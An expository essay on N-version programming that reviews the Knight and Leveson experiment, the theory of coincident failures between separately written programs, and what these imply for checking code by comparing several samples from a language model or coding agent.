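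Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, show how a model can be confident and wrong. In one example, a model wrote two programs with similar confidence, but one correctly compared every pair of numbers in a list and the other wrongly compared only neighbours. They tested 17 measures of uncertainty on four models with seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The best measure for each model and benchmark ranked a failing program as riskier than a passing one only 60–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the measures compared the text of several samples, but none compared what the programs printed.

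A stricter threshold for agreement accepts fewer wrong results but also rejects more right ones. Wei and colleagues set a threshold that accepted only 5% of wrong results. It also rejected about 60% of right results when all samples came from Qwen3-8B, and about 28% when half came from GLM4-9B. These figures apply only to tasks with one right behaviour, because the study excluded open-ended tasks.

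Problems on which programs agree can be less risky than the rest and still account for many of the errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared programs from four models on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests. The four programs behaved alike on 147 of the 164 problems, and the agreed solution passed on 95.2% of these, which leaves seven failures. On the 17 problems where the programs differed, the pass rate was 52.9%, which leaves eight. A user who investigated only the disagreements would have checked about a tenth of the problems and found about half the failures.

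*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the most detailed audit of agreement as a confidence signal, though it covers question answering rather than code. In the study, 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, for a total of 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement correlated positively with a correct majority answer in every comparison, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

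GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers but benefited least from that consistency. On 77% of GPQA results, at least four fifths of its answers were the same, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. In a small follow-up with Claude models, the most consistent model was also not the most accurate. Agreement between models from different companies offered limited protection against error, because when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 50–71% of cases, compared with 27–38% expected by chance.

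The 48% figure should not be applied to programs. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, and some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though on only 48 questions. Some GPQA questions may also have wrong answer keys. Agreement was a better guide on AIME, where many more wrong answers are possible, and most programs have even more possible outputs.

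A similar gap between consistency and accuracy appears in code. In the experiment by Valentin and colleagues, GPT-4's programs disagreed on 8.2% of HumanEval comparisons and were wrong on 11.4% of inputs. For the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, disagreement fell to 0.8%, but the error rate fell only to 6.1%. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the benchmark itself. Most of the others are errors that Sonnet repeated across samples, so drawing more samples at the same settings would rarely expose them.

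## The Knight and Leveson experiment

The case for N-version programming rested on the assumption that programs written by different people fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). By their account, no earlier experiment could have done so. In two of those experiments, the researchers accepted any output on which both versions agreed, so they would have missed an error common to both.

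### The program and its authors

Twenty-seven students each wrote a version, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The task, known as the Launch Interceptor Program, came from an aerospace company, and it is the missile program that Ron and colleagues gave to coding agents forty years later. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and works in four steps:

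1. It tests 15 conditions, such as whether two consecutive points are further apart than a given distance, or whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.
2. It combines the 15 answers in pairs. One of its inputs states, for each pair, whether both conditions must hold, either is enough, or the pair doesn't matter.
3. It reduces the resulting 15-by-15 table to 15 final answers, using another input that marks which conditions are relevant.
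4. It signals a launch only if all 15 final answers are true.

For each input, Knight and Leveson collected 241 true-or-false values, made up of a table of 225, a list of 15 answers and the launch decision.

The students wrote their programs in Pascal. They could consult textbooks but not each other, and they sent questions about the specification by email. If a question exposed a general flaw, every student received the answer. The specification had few flaws left, because an earlier experiment had used it and Knight and Leveson had rewritten the parts that caused trouble. On average, the students spent about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 hours designing and writing the program, and 27 hours debugging. The finished programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long.

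Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of 200 cases for each program because a common set would have filtered out the shared faults they wanted to study.

Knight and Leveson then ran all the accepted programs on the same million random inputs. They checked the outputs against a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already been through several million tests in the earlier experiment. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's. This check would have missed a fault common to all 28 programs, but detecting such a fault would only have increased the number of coincident failures.

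### How often versions failed together

Six versions never failed. Of the other 21, the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and 17 failed on fewer than 0.1%. Even so, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs:

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Many coincident failures involved versions from both universities, so they were probably not all caused by students having the same teachers. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on 936 of the 1,000,000 inputs, so if failures were independent, the two versions would be expected to share about 0.3 failures (323 × 936 / 1,000,000).

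Most pairs were much less alike. The published counts imply that when one version failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, far more than the 0.05% or so expected if failures were independent. Even so, comparing two randomly chosen versions would have exposed at least 98% of the failures of either one. This average depends heavily on the worst version, which produced half of all the failures. No Virginia version shared more than 52 of that version's 9,656 failures. Comparing versions 8 and 20 could have exposed a failure of version 8 only if the two wrong outputs differed.

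### The statistical test

Knight and Leveson calculated how many coincident failures to expect under failure independence. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the versions' failure rates. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that only version 1 fails is the same product with p₁ in place of (1 − p₁), which equals P₀ × p₁ / (1 − p₁). Adding the corresponding terms for all the versions gives P₁, the probability that exactly one fails:

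P₁ = P₀ × [p₁ / (1 − p₁) + p₂ / (1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇ / (1 − p₂₇)].

In all remaining cases, two or more fail:

P(two or more) = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

With the observed failure rates, these formulas give the expected numbers below.

| Versions failing | Inputs expected under independence | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| One | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Two or more | 127 | 1,255 |

Both columns have the same total number of failures, but in the experiment the failures were concentrated on fewer inputs, so there were slightly more inputs on which every version was right. The difference is most extreme for larger groups of versions. If failures were independent, three or more versions would be expected to fail together on less than one of the million inputs, but they did so on 704.

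To decide whether chance could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson treated the million inputs as a million independent trials. If K is the number of inputs on which two or more versions fail, n is the number of inputs and P is the probability of two or more failures, then

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

measures how many standard deviations K lies from its expected value. Here one standard deviation is about 11 inputs, and the observed count exceeds the expected one by more than 1,100. Knight and Leveson reported a z of 100.51. They needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99% level.

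Rejection at that level means that, if failures were independent, an excess large enough to pass the threshold would occur less than 1% of the time. It does not mean that the programs are 99% likely to be dependent. It also does not measure how strong the dependence is, since with a million inputs even a modest dependence could have passed the threshold. Comparing 1,255 with 127 shows the size of the effect. Shape of Code notes that the normal approximation behind z is unreliable when probabilities are close to zero, but that the gap here is too large for this to matter.

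The test also treats the 27 versions as a group, so it doesn't show that every pair was dependent. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. They wrote that N-version programming might still work but could be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independence. They advised against using it in critical systems until more evidence was available.

### Which mistakes coincided

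Knight and Leveson located 45 faults, as many as seven in a single program. Some were ordinary slips. One program passed a function the coordinate y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures. But about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these were generally more obscure.

Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of small angles are nearly equal. The cosines of 0 and 0.001 radians differ by only 0.0000005, so a comparison with limited precision may treat them as the same. Programs that contain the same mistake can still rarely fail together. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

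Another shared fault concerned the angle formed by three points on a straight line. This angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point it is measured at, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, because the surrounding code differed. The first version also failed on all 37 of the inputs that caused the second to fail. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, and thought none of the shared faults came from the specification.

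*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced each version's failures to their faults. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Other, apparently different errors caused failures on the same inputs because certain special cases were difficult in several parts of the problem.

Suppose three radar points lie almost on a straight line. One version calculates the area of the triangle they form, gets a tiny negative number from rounding, and crashes when it takes the square root. Another calculates the circle through the points and divides by an area of nearly zero. The faults are in different functions and might seem unrelated, but both programs fail when the points line up.

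*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a study with Paul Ammann that mapped some of the inputs on which these programs failed. Knight and Ammann varied two coordinates and kept the rest fixed. The failures filled solid regions, with no correct outputs inside. They mapped one region using points 0.2 apart, but another was so small that they used points a millionth apart. If the failure regions of two versions overlap, both versions fail on every input in the overlap, even if different faults cause the failures. Small regions also help explain how a program's own tests can miss a fault, since a test input can be very close to a region without falling inside it.

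### The dispute

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them almost five years after first reporting the experiment, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections one by one.

The critics called the participants "classroom programmers", and most of them did have less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Inexperience explains why programs contain faults, but the critics also needed it to explain why the faults coincided. Knight and Leveson suggested that students' mistakes might well be more random than those of professionals. They also mentioned a participant with over ten years of professional experience whose program's failures were correlated with those of a novice's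 program from the other university. One example doesn't prove that experience makes no difference, but the critics had no evidence that it does. Their own experiments had also used students.

Shape of Code makes a related argument, that later experiments had much lower error rates and that using students probably explains the high rate in 1986. But two large later experiments also used students, and their versions failed on a larger share of inputs than the 1986 versions did. These experiments used a different program and different inputs, so their failure rates are hard to compare with the 1986 rate.

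The objection to the acceptance test is stronger. If its 200 cases resembled the million used later, a program that failed on one input in a thousand had an 82% chance of passing, and even the worst version had a 14% chance. A few thousand more cases would have caught several of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs beforehand and that the acceptance test was only meant to confirm that the versions were suitable for the experiment. They added that the versions' average failure rate, 0.07%, was much lower than the 27% in one of the critics' experiments, though they conceded that the critics may have chosen especially difficult inputs.

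More testing leaves fewer faulty versions. Bishop reports a flight-control project at the University of Iowa and Rockwell in which seven of 12 programs had no known faults after one acceptance test, and 11 had none after a second. But the failures that remain may not be independent. In a six-version experiment by Avizienis and Lyu, testing before acceptance removed 82 faults, of which two were identical. Of the 11 faults found afterwards, two were identical. These numbers are small, but shared faults seem to survive testing better than others. A plausible reason, offered by Knight and Leveson, is that people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

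The critics also argued that Knight and Leveson had not followed the N-version method, which the critics described as a rigorous process with rules for communication and isolation. Knight and Leveson answered that they had used the method as Avizienis had published it, and that some of their programmers had worked 3,000 miles apart. They also objected that the newer process left less room for the versions to differ, because the critics' specification had 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, while their own had six pages and left the choice of algorithms open.

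The critics may be right that a stricter process produces fewer shared faults, but nobody had shown it by having teams write the same program under both processes. Bishop counts eight groups of similar faults among the 27 programs of the 1986 experiment and two in each of two newer projects that used the stricter process, and calls the reduction perhaps the most important improvement. But 27 programs form 351 pairs that could share a fault, while the six and 12 programs in the newer projects form only 15 and 66. Relative to the number of pairs, the stricter process shows no clear advantage.

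Joseph objected to how Knight and Leveson counted failures. He argued that a system of several versions gives a wrong result only when they make similar errors at the same time, so versions that fail in different ways should not count against it. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it produces no result when one is required. That is reasonable for an aircraft in flight, but Joseph's definition fits a researcher who can stop to investigate when two outputs differ. To answer a related complaint, a student at Virginia repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 values and got the same results. This suggests that versions that failed together usually had the same values wrong, and so gave identical wrong outputs.

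ORA's *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994) questions whether every difference from the gold program was a fault. Because of the consistent comparison problem, correct programs can disagree in borderline cases, such as when a distance almost exactly equals the limit. If two versions used the same formula and the gold program used another, Knight and Leveson would have counted a coincident failure in such cases even though neither version was faulty. Their shared function for comparing numbers reduced this risk but could not remove it. The published counts don't show how many of the 1,255 cases were borderline, but nearly all would have to be for the excess to disappear. The forgotten straight-line case was a real mistake unrelated to rounding.

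Bishop doubts that the Launch Interceptor Program is typical, because it is especially prone to error masking. Many of its conditions are true if at least one set of points has some property, so a mistake about one set is visible only when no other set has that property. The inputs that make a mistake visible are the same for every version. Suppose two versions independently misjudge a set of points on a share q of inputs each, and such a mistake is visible on a share s. Then each version visibly fails on a share q × s, and both fail together on q² × s. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only q² × s². Coincident failures are therefore 1/s times as common as independence predicts, or ten times as common if s is 10%.

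Bishop estimates that masking could increase coincident failures in this program by a factor of 10 to 100. Masking could therefore explain much of the excess, though probably not the excess for versions 8 and 20, which failed together a thousand times as often as predicted. The test result is still valid because the failures did coincide, but a program with less masking might show a much smaller excess.

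### Later experiments with human programmers

The NASA study, published in 1991 as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, let researchers check this. Sixty programmers from four universities wrote 20 versions of an aerospace navigation program that calculates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may be broken. Bishop notes that this program consists mostly of arithmetic and leaves little room for masking. The versions' failures were still dependent, and Kelly, one of the critics, was in the group that reached this conclusion.

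Bishop writes that a majority vote among three NASA versions failed, on average, a quarter as often as a single version. The rates that Knight and Leveson quote for the same study imply that it failed a thirtieth as often, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Many of the shared faults came from misunderstanding the specification, which still contained errors and ambiguities. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which appears to describe the same 20 programs, reports that testing found 61 distinct faults, fewer than 12% of which were positively correlated. One type of fault affected as many as 14 components, but most of the shared faults were trivial and easy to find by testing.

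In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), Cai, Lyu (one of the original critics) and Vouk used the same navigation problem with a corrected specification. In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates in Hong Kong each wrote a version in C. After an acceptance test of about 1,200 cases, the researchers ran every version on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty versions never failed, and the other four failed two, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 times.

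Only two pairs of versions failed on the same inputs, one pair on 25 inputs and the other on 32. Both pairs included version 34, a poor program whose programmers had typed in some of the answers to particular tests instead of having the program calculate them. Cai and colleagues conclude that their data support N-version programming.

Their counts allow a comparison with 1986. When one of the Hong Kong versions failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 0.07% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the Launch Interceptor versions. Failure independence predicts about 63 shared failures over all the pairs, close to the 57 observed. This does not mean that the versions were independent, because the individual pairs don't fit the prediction:

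| Pair | Shared failures expected under independence | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Versions 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
| Versions 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |
| Versions 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |

Version 29 failed only in exceptional situations, such as when noise made several sensors appear faulty. Version 22 failed mostly when a single sensor broke during operation. Their faults caused failures under different conditions, so the two versions failed together less often than they would have by chance. With only four faulty versions, however, this result could easily have been different.

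Cai and colleagues found fewer coincident failures than the earlier experiments, but they changed too many things at once to show why. Their specification was better than NASA's, their teams were larger, and they believe that programming courses had since taught students to avoid errors such as dividing by zero. They also used a much longer acceptance test than Knight and Leveson and gave every team the same cases, which removes a shared fault from all the versions that contain it. Knight and Leveson had tried to avoid this effect.

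The faults found before acceptance suggest that testing accounted for much of the difference. Thirteen of the 34 Hong Kong versions set the display mode incorrectly, and seven had a fatal initialisation error. Four teams forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits, a step that 11 of the NASA teams had also forgotten 17 years earlier in another country and another programming language. Testing removed most of the Hong Kong teams' shared mistakes before the researchers began counting coincident failures. Someone who compares two newly written programs doesn't have this protection unless they test both first.

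## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

In the Knight and Leveson experiment, two or more programs failed on the same input about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, even though some of the students who wrote them worked 3,000 miles apart. Contact between programmers is not necessary to explain this. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* that if some inputs are harder to get right than others, programs written in complete isolation will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

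*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) explains shared failures using the example of two emergency cooling pumps of the same type. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh for all such pumps, so the other is more likely to fail too. Similarly, if one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it.

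### The difficulty of an input

Eckhardt and Lee imagine a population of programs that could be written from a specification, each with some probability of being written. The difficulty of an input x, θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn from this population fails on x.

Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five inputs and four possible programs, which have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. An input's difficulty is the total probability of the programs that fail on it. The first three programs fail on the fourth input, so its difficulty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. No program fails on the first input, which makes up 99% of use, so its difficulty is 0. The other inputs have difficulties of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

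An input's difficulty depends partly on how people produce the programs. A clearer specification can lower it, and so can an acceptance test that rejects every program that fails on that input. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

### Two programs from the same source

Take two programs drawn separately from one population. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur in use, gives

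P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the average failure rate of a single program. Its square is the rate at which two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance of the difficulty, is the average squared distance between an input's difficulty and the mean, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

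The three cases below have the same average failure rate and differ only in how the difficulty is spread.

| Difficulty | One program fails | Both fail | Second fails, given that the first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every input | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 on a fifth of inputs, 0 on the rest | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 on a tenth of inputs, 0 on the rest | 10% | 10% | 100% |

In the first case the failures are independent, and a second program exposes nine failures in ten. In the last case every program fails on the same tenth of inputs, so a second program exposes none of the failures. Littlewood and colleagues' five-input example is close to this extreme. In that example, a program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average, and two programs fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

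Even if no input is very difficult, separately written programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee show this with a hypothetical population of programs in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. The average failure rate is only about 0.02%. On their figures, two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts. A second program can still be a very useful check, because it would fail in only about 3% of the cases where the first did and would therefore expose at least 97% of the first program's failures.

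The Launch Interceptor programs also had a low average difficulty that varied widely between inputs, where difficulty is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. If the 27 versions are treated as random draws from one population, their failure counts imply an average difficulty of 0.07% with a standard deviation of about 0.35%, five times the mean. When one version failed, any given other version failed on the same input only 1.8% of the time.

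The formula gives an average over all possible pairs of programs from a population. In the Hong Kong experiment, versions 22 and 29 never failed together, although 17 shared failures would be expected if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee explain that a pair like this doesn't refute the theory, just as two heads in two tosses don't prove that a coin is biased.

### Two programs from different sources

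Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs developed in different ways, for example by teams that must use different programming languages or testing methods. Each source has its own difficulty for every input, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x). For one program from each source,

P(both fail) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

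The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If each input is equally hard for A and B, the covariance equals the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

Suppose programs from A always fail on one tenth of the inputs and never on the rest, while programs from B always fail on a different tenth.

| Pair | Joint rate under independence | Variance or covariance | Both fail |
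|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs from A | 1% | +9% | 10% |
| Two programs from B | 1% | +9% | 10% |
| One from each | 1% | −1% | 0% |

Two programs from A make exactly the same errors, so comparing them reveals none of those errors. A program from A never fails on the same input as a program from B, so whenever either one fails, their outputs differ.

Bishop describes real faults that behaved this way in the reactor-protection programs. Two programs calculated the same yes-or-no value, recorded as 1 or 0. A fault in one program could only produce a wrong 1, and a fault in the other could only produce a wrong 0. Since only one of those values can be wrong for a given input, the two faults could never make both programs wrong at once.

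Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance between programs' failures in a real project. They report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call that experiment rather contrived. Almeida and colleagues found negative correlation in some pairs of one human-written and one model-written program, but describe it as rare.

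Two sources can be better than one even if their covariance is positive. The square of θ_A − θ_B can't be negative, which implies that

E[θ_A × θ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) / 2.

A mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of the rates for an A pair and a B pair. Littlewood concludes that someone who knows that A and B differ, but has no reason to prefer two programs from A to two from B, should take one of each.

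The rule doesn't apply if one source is much worse. Suppose programs from A have a difficulty of 0.2 on 5% of inputs and 0 elsewhere, so they fail on 1% of inputs and two of them fail together on 0.2%. Programs from B have a difficulty of 0.3 on every input. The failures of a mixed pair are independent, but both programs fail on 0.3% of inputs, compared with 0.2% for two programs from A. The user would also have to investigate mismatches on about 30% of inputs. A weak model can therefore be a poor choice for checking a strong one, even if their mistakes are unrelated.

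### Samples from a language model

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that programs are random draws from one population, and they expected few experiments with human programmers to meet this condition strictly. Programs sampled from a language model meet it almost exactly. With a fixed prompt and settings, a model defines a probability distribution over programs. If each session starts without access to earlier versions or notes on them, each program is an independent draw from that distribution.

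Programs can therefore be sampled independently and still fail on the same input. The chance that a second program repeats the first one's error depends on how close the difficulty, θ, is to 0 or 1. Suppose a model adds the faulty cleaning step to one in ten of its reaction-time programs. The difficulty for the researcher's table is then 0.1, and if the first program contains the fault, a second will avoid it nine times in ten. If the model instead adds the step to 95% of its programs, the difficulty is 0.95 and a second program will almost always repeat the error.

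For an average failure rate μ, the variance of the difficulty can't exceed μ(1 − μ), and it reaches this limit when every input has a difficulty of exactly 0 or 1. Dividing the variance by its limit gives a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1:

ρ = Var(θ) / (μ(1 − μ)).

This is the correlation between the failures of two samples. In the three cases with a 10% failure rate, ρ is 0, 0.44 and 1. It also gives the chance that a second sample fails on an input where the first has failed:

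P(second fails, given that the first fails) = μ + ρ(1 − μ).

### The limit at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next piece of text. In principle it then writes the same program every time, so each input has a difficulty of either 0 or 1, and ρ is 1 unless the program is right on every input or wrong on every input. Comparing a second sample with the first therefore can't reveal any errors, however accurate the model is. In practice, small numerical differences between runs can change the text, but they don't reliably produce different programs.

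Raising the temperature can move the probability of failure on each input away from 0 and 1, though it may also introduce new mistakes. Suppose a model's programs always fail on a tenth of inputs at temperature zero and never fail on the rest. At a higher temperature, each program fails with probability 0.6 on those inputs and 0.05 on the others. A single program now fails slightly more often, on 10.5% of inputs, but two programs fail together on only 3.8% instead of 10%.

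A higher temperature won't help if every sample still makes the same mistake. All 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for the ambiguous task about repeated connections kept one copy, so the difficulty of inputs with repeated connections was probably close to 1. Changing the prompt or the model creates a new source with its own difficulty for each input, and Littlewood and Miller's formula then applies.

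### Are samples less independent than programmers?

People who doubt that a model can check itself often say that its samples are less independent than programs by different people. In terms of the theory, this means that, for the same specification, inputs and average failure rate,

Var(θ_model) > Var(θ_people).

The condition about equal failure rates is necessary because a more accurate source has less room for variance. If the rates differ, ρ is a better comparison, as these invented figures show:

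| | Different people | One model |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 10% | 2% |
| Both fail | 3% | 1.5% |
| Var(θ) | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| ρ | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Second fails, given that the first fails | 30% | 75% |

In this example, the model's programs fail less often than the human programs, both singly and in pairs, and their difficulty has a smaller variance. But a second sample from the model is correct on only a quarter of the inputs where the first fails, while a second human program is correct on 70% of the inputs where the first human program fails. The hypothesis can therefore be true in terms of ρ even if two samples from the model are safer than two programs by different people.

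One argument for the hypothesis treats a model as a single programmer who forgets each attempt before starting the next. Programmers differ in what they find hard, and the inequality for mixed pairs implies that two attempts by one programmer fail together, on average, at least as often as attempts by two different programmers. If a model is like one programmer, its samples should be less independent than programs written by different programmers.

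But a model learns from code written by very many people, and its samples might reproduce some of that code's variety. If one programmer in ten omits a case, a model might omit it in one sample out of ten, or it might follow the majority and never omit it. It might also learn to make a mistake that few competent programmers make. The theory doesn't predict which of these happens.

### Data that would test the hypothesis

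A fair test needs many programs from one model and many programs by different people, all written from the same specification. They should use the same programming language, pass the same acceptance test if there is one, and run on the same inputs. An oracle then shows which programs fail on each input. If k out of n programs fail on an input, the share of pairs in which both fail is

k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

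The average of this share over the inputs estimates P(both fail), and subtracting the square of the average failure rate from it estimates Var(θ). Using (k/n)² instead of this share would overstate P(both fail), because it would also count each program paired with itself.

Running more inputs can't make up for having too few programs. With only three programs, even a million inputs give a poor idea of what a fourth would do. Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2001 that difficulty was unlikely to be measurable in practice, because measuring it would take many independently developed programs. Language models can now produce many programs cheaply, but comparing these with human-written programs still depends on expensive experiments or on archives such as those of programming contests.

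Almeida and colleagues applied both theories to large collections of human and model programs, but their main comparisons pooled programs from many models. Two programs drawn from such a pool often come from different models. By the inequality for mixed pairs, they fail together no more often than pairs from the same model do on average. The pooled results may therefore make one model's samples look more independent than they are.

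In the experiment with 16 models on short Python tasks, both programs came from the same model. The 47% calculated earlier for MBPP counts identical wrong outputs twice, so both programs were wrong in at least half that share of comparisons, or about 23%. The average error rate was 30%, so when one program was wrong, the other was also wrong more than three quarters of the time.

That is far above the 1.8% for the Launch Interceptor programs, but comparing the two figures doesn't test the hypothesis. The students' programs had passed an acceptance test and all performed one task. MBPP has hundreds of tasks, and some may be easy for a model and others nearly impossible, which adds to the variation in difficulty. People writing programs for the same tasks might also have often failed together.

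Wrong reference solutions also distort the measurement. Correct programs are marked as failing on the affected inputs, so those inputs appear to have a difficulty of 1 even for a source that always writes correct programs. A few such inputs can greatly increase the apparent variance for an accurate model, because it makes few real errors. A study should therefore have someone check the inputs on which nearly all programs fail.

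### Failing together and giving the same wrong output

Eckhardt and Lee counted two programs as failing together whenever both were wrong on the same input, even if their wrong outputs differed. They were considering critical systems, such as flight control, that have no safe state to fall back on if the programs disagree. But a researcher who compares two programs' results misses a joint failure only when both give the same wrong output.

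The theory can be extended to cover these. Let θ_w(x) be the probability that a program gives the particular wrong output w on input x. Adding these probabilities over all wrong outputs gives θ(x). For two programs from the same source,

P(same wrong output on x) = the sum of θ_w(x)² over all wrong outputs w.

The probability that both programs give the same wrong output on x is at most θ(x)², the probability that both fail. The two are equal only if every failure on x produces the same output. The table shows the difference for the earlier case in which θ is 0.5 on a fifth of inputs and 0 on the rest.

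| Equally likely wrong outputs for each difficult input | Both fail | Same wrong output | Different wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

When the output is yes or no, two programs that are both wrong on an input always give the same answer, so the number of inputs on which both fail is exactly the number of errors that comparison misses. When the output is a number or a table, two wrong programs can give different answers, which comparison would catch, so counting shared failures may greatly overstate the number of missed errors.

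The size of the overestimate depends on whether the programs share one mistake or make unrelated ones. A model's samples could therefore fail together less often than human programs but give the same wrong output more often, if the model tends to repeat one particular mistake. Testing for this requires the wrong outputs, but Almeida and colleagues' analysis uses only whether each program passed or failed each test. That is enough to estimate θ but not to distinguish shared mistakes from unrelated ones.

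## The experiment repeated with coding agents

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues published a repeat of the Knight and Leveson experiment that used coding agents instead of students. They gave the agents the 1986 specification word for word, along with 15 worked examples and the function for comparing real numbers. A short prompt described the task, the file formats and the programming language but didn't suggest an algorithm.

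The experiment ran 23 models in five agent harnesses: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each model wrote the program once in each of three languages, Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in all. No model ran in more than one harness, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a harness from that of its models. The newest models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors.

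For the 2026 experiment, Ron and colleagues kept the acceptance test of 200 random cases, the million random inputs, the statistical test, and the rule that a version fails if any of its 241 output values is wrong. They wrote a new oracle in Python and made every possible input value equally likely. Knight and Leveson say in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their own inputs followed what people at Boeing considered a realistic pattern of use.

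Forty-eight of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance test. Of the 21 that didn't, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed immediately, and only four gave a wrong output. All six Cursor programs passed, but only eight of Gemini's 15 did. Shape of Code points out that the agents had no chance to fix rejected programs. In the 1986 experiment, all 27 versions eventually passed.

### Which versions failed together

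Twenty-seven of the 48 versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the versions failed independently. The z-statistic is 29.2, far above the threshold for rejecting independence.

Ron and colleagues don't list every version's failures, but their averages, percentiles and pair counts fit the following breakdown:

| Number of versions | Failures in each | Failures shared with another version |
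|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | none |
| 16 | 419 | all 419 |
| 1 | about 970 | the same 419 |
| 1 | 10,469 | the same 419 |
| 2 | 10 | another 10, the same for both |
| 1 | about 435 | none |

Eighteen versions therefore failed on the same 419 inputs, and two versions failed on the same ten. On every other input, at most one version failed, so comparing its output with that of any of the other 47 would have exposed the failure.

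The 18 versions came from all three languages. Ron and colleagues calculated the correlation between the failures of each pair of versions, which equals 1 when both fail on exactly the same inputs. The correlation was 1 for 81 of the 146 measurable pairs written in different languages, and the counts imply that it was 1 for 40 of the 64 measurable pairs written in the same language. Changing the harness made a similarly small difference. The correlation was 1 for 87 of 158 pairs from different harnesses, compared with 34 of 52 from the same one.

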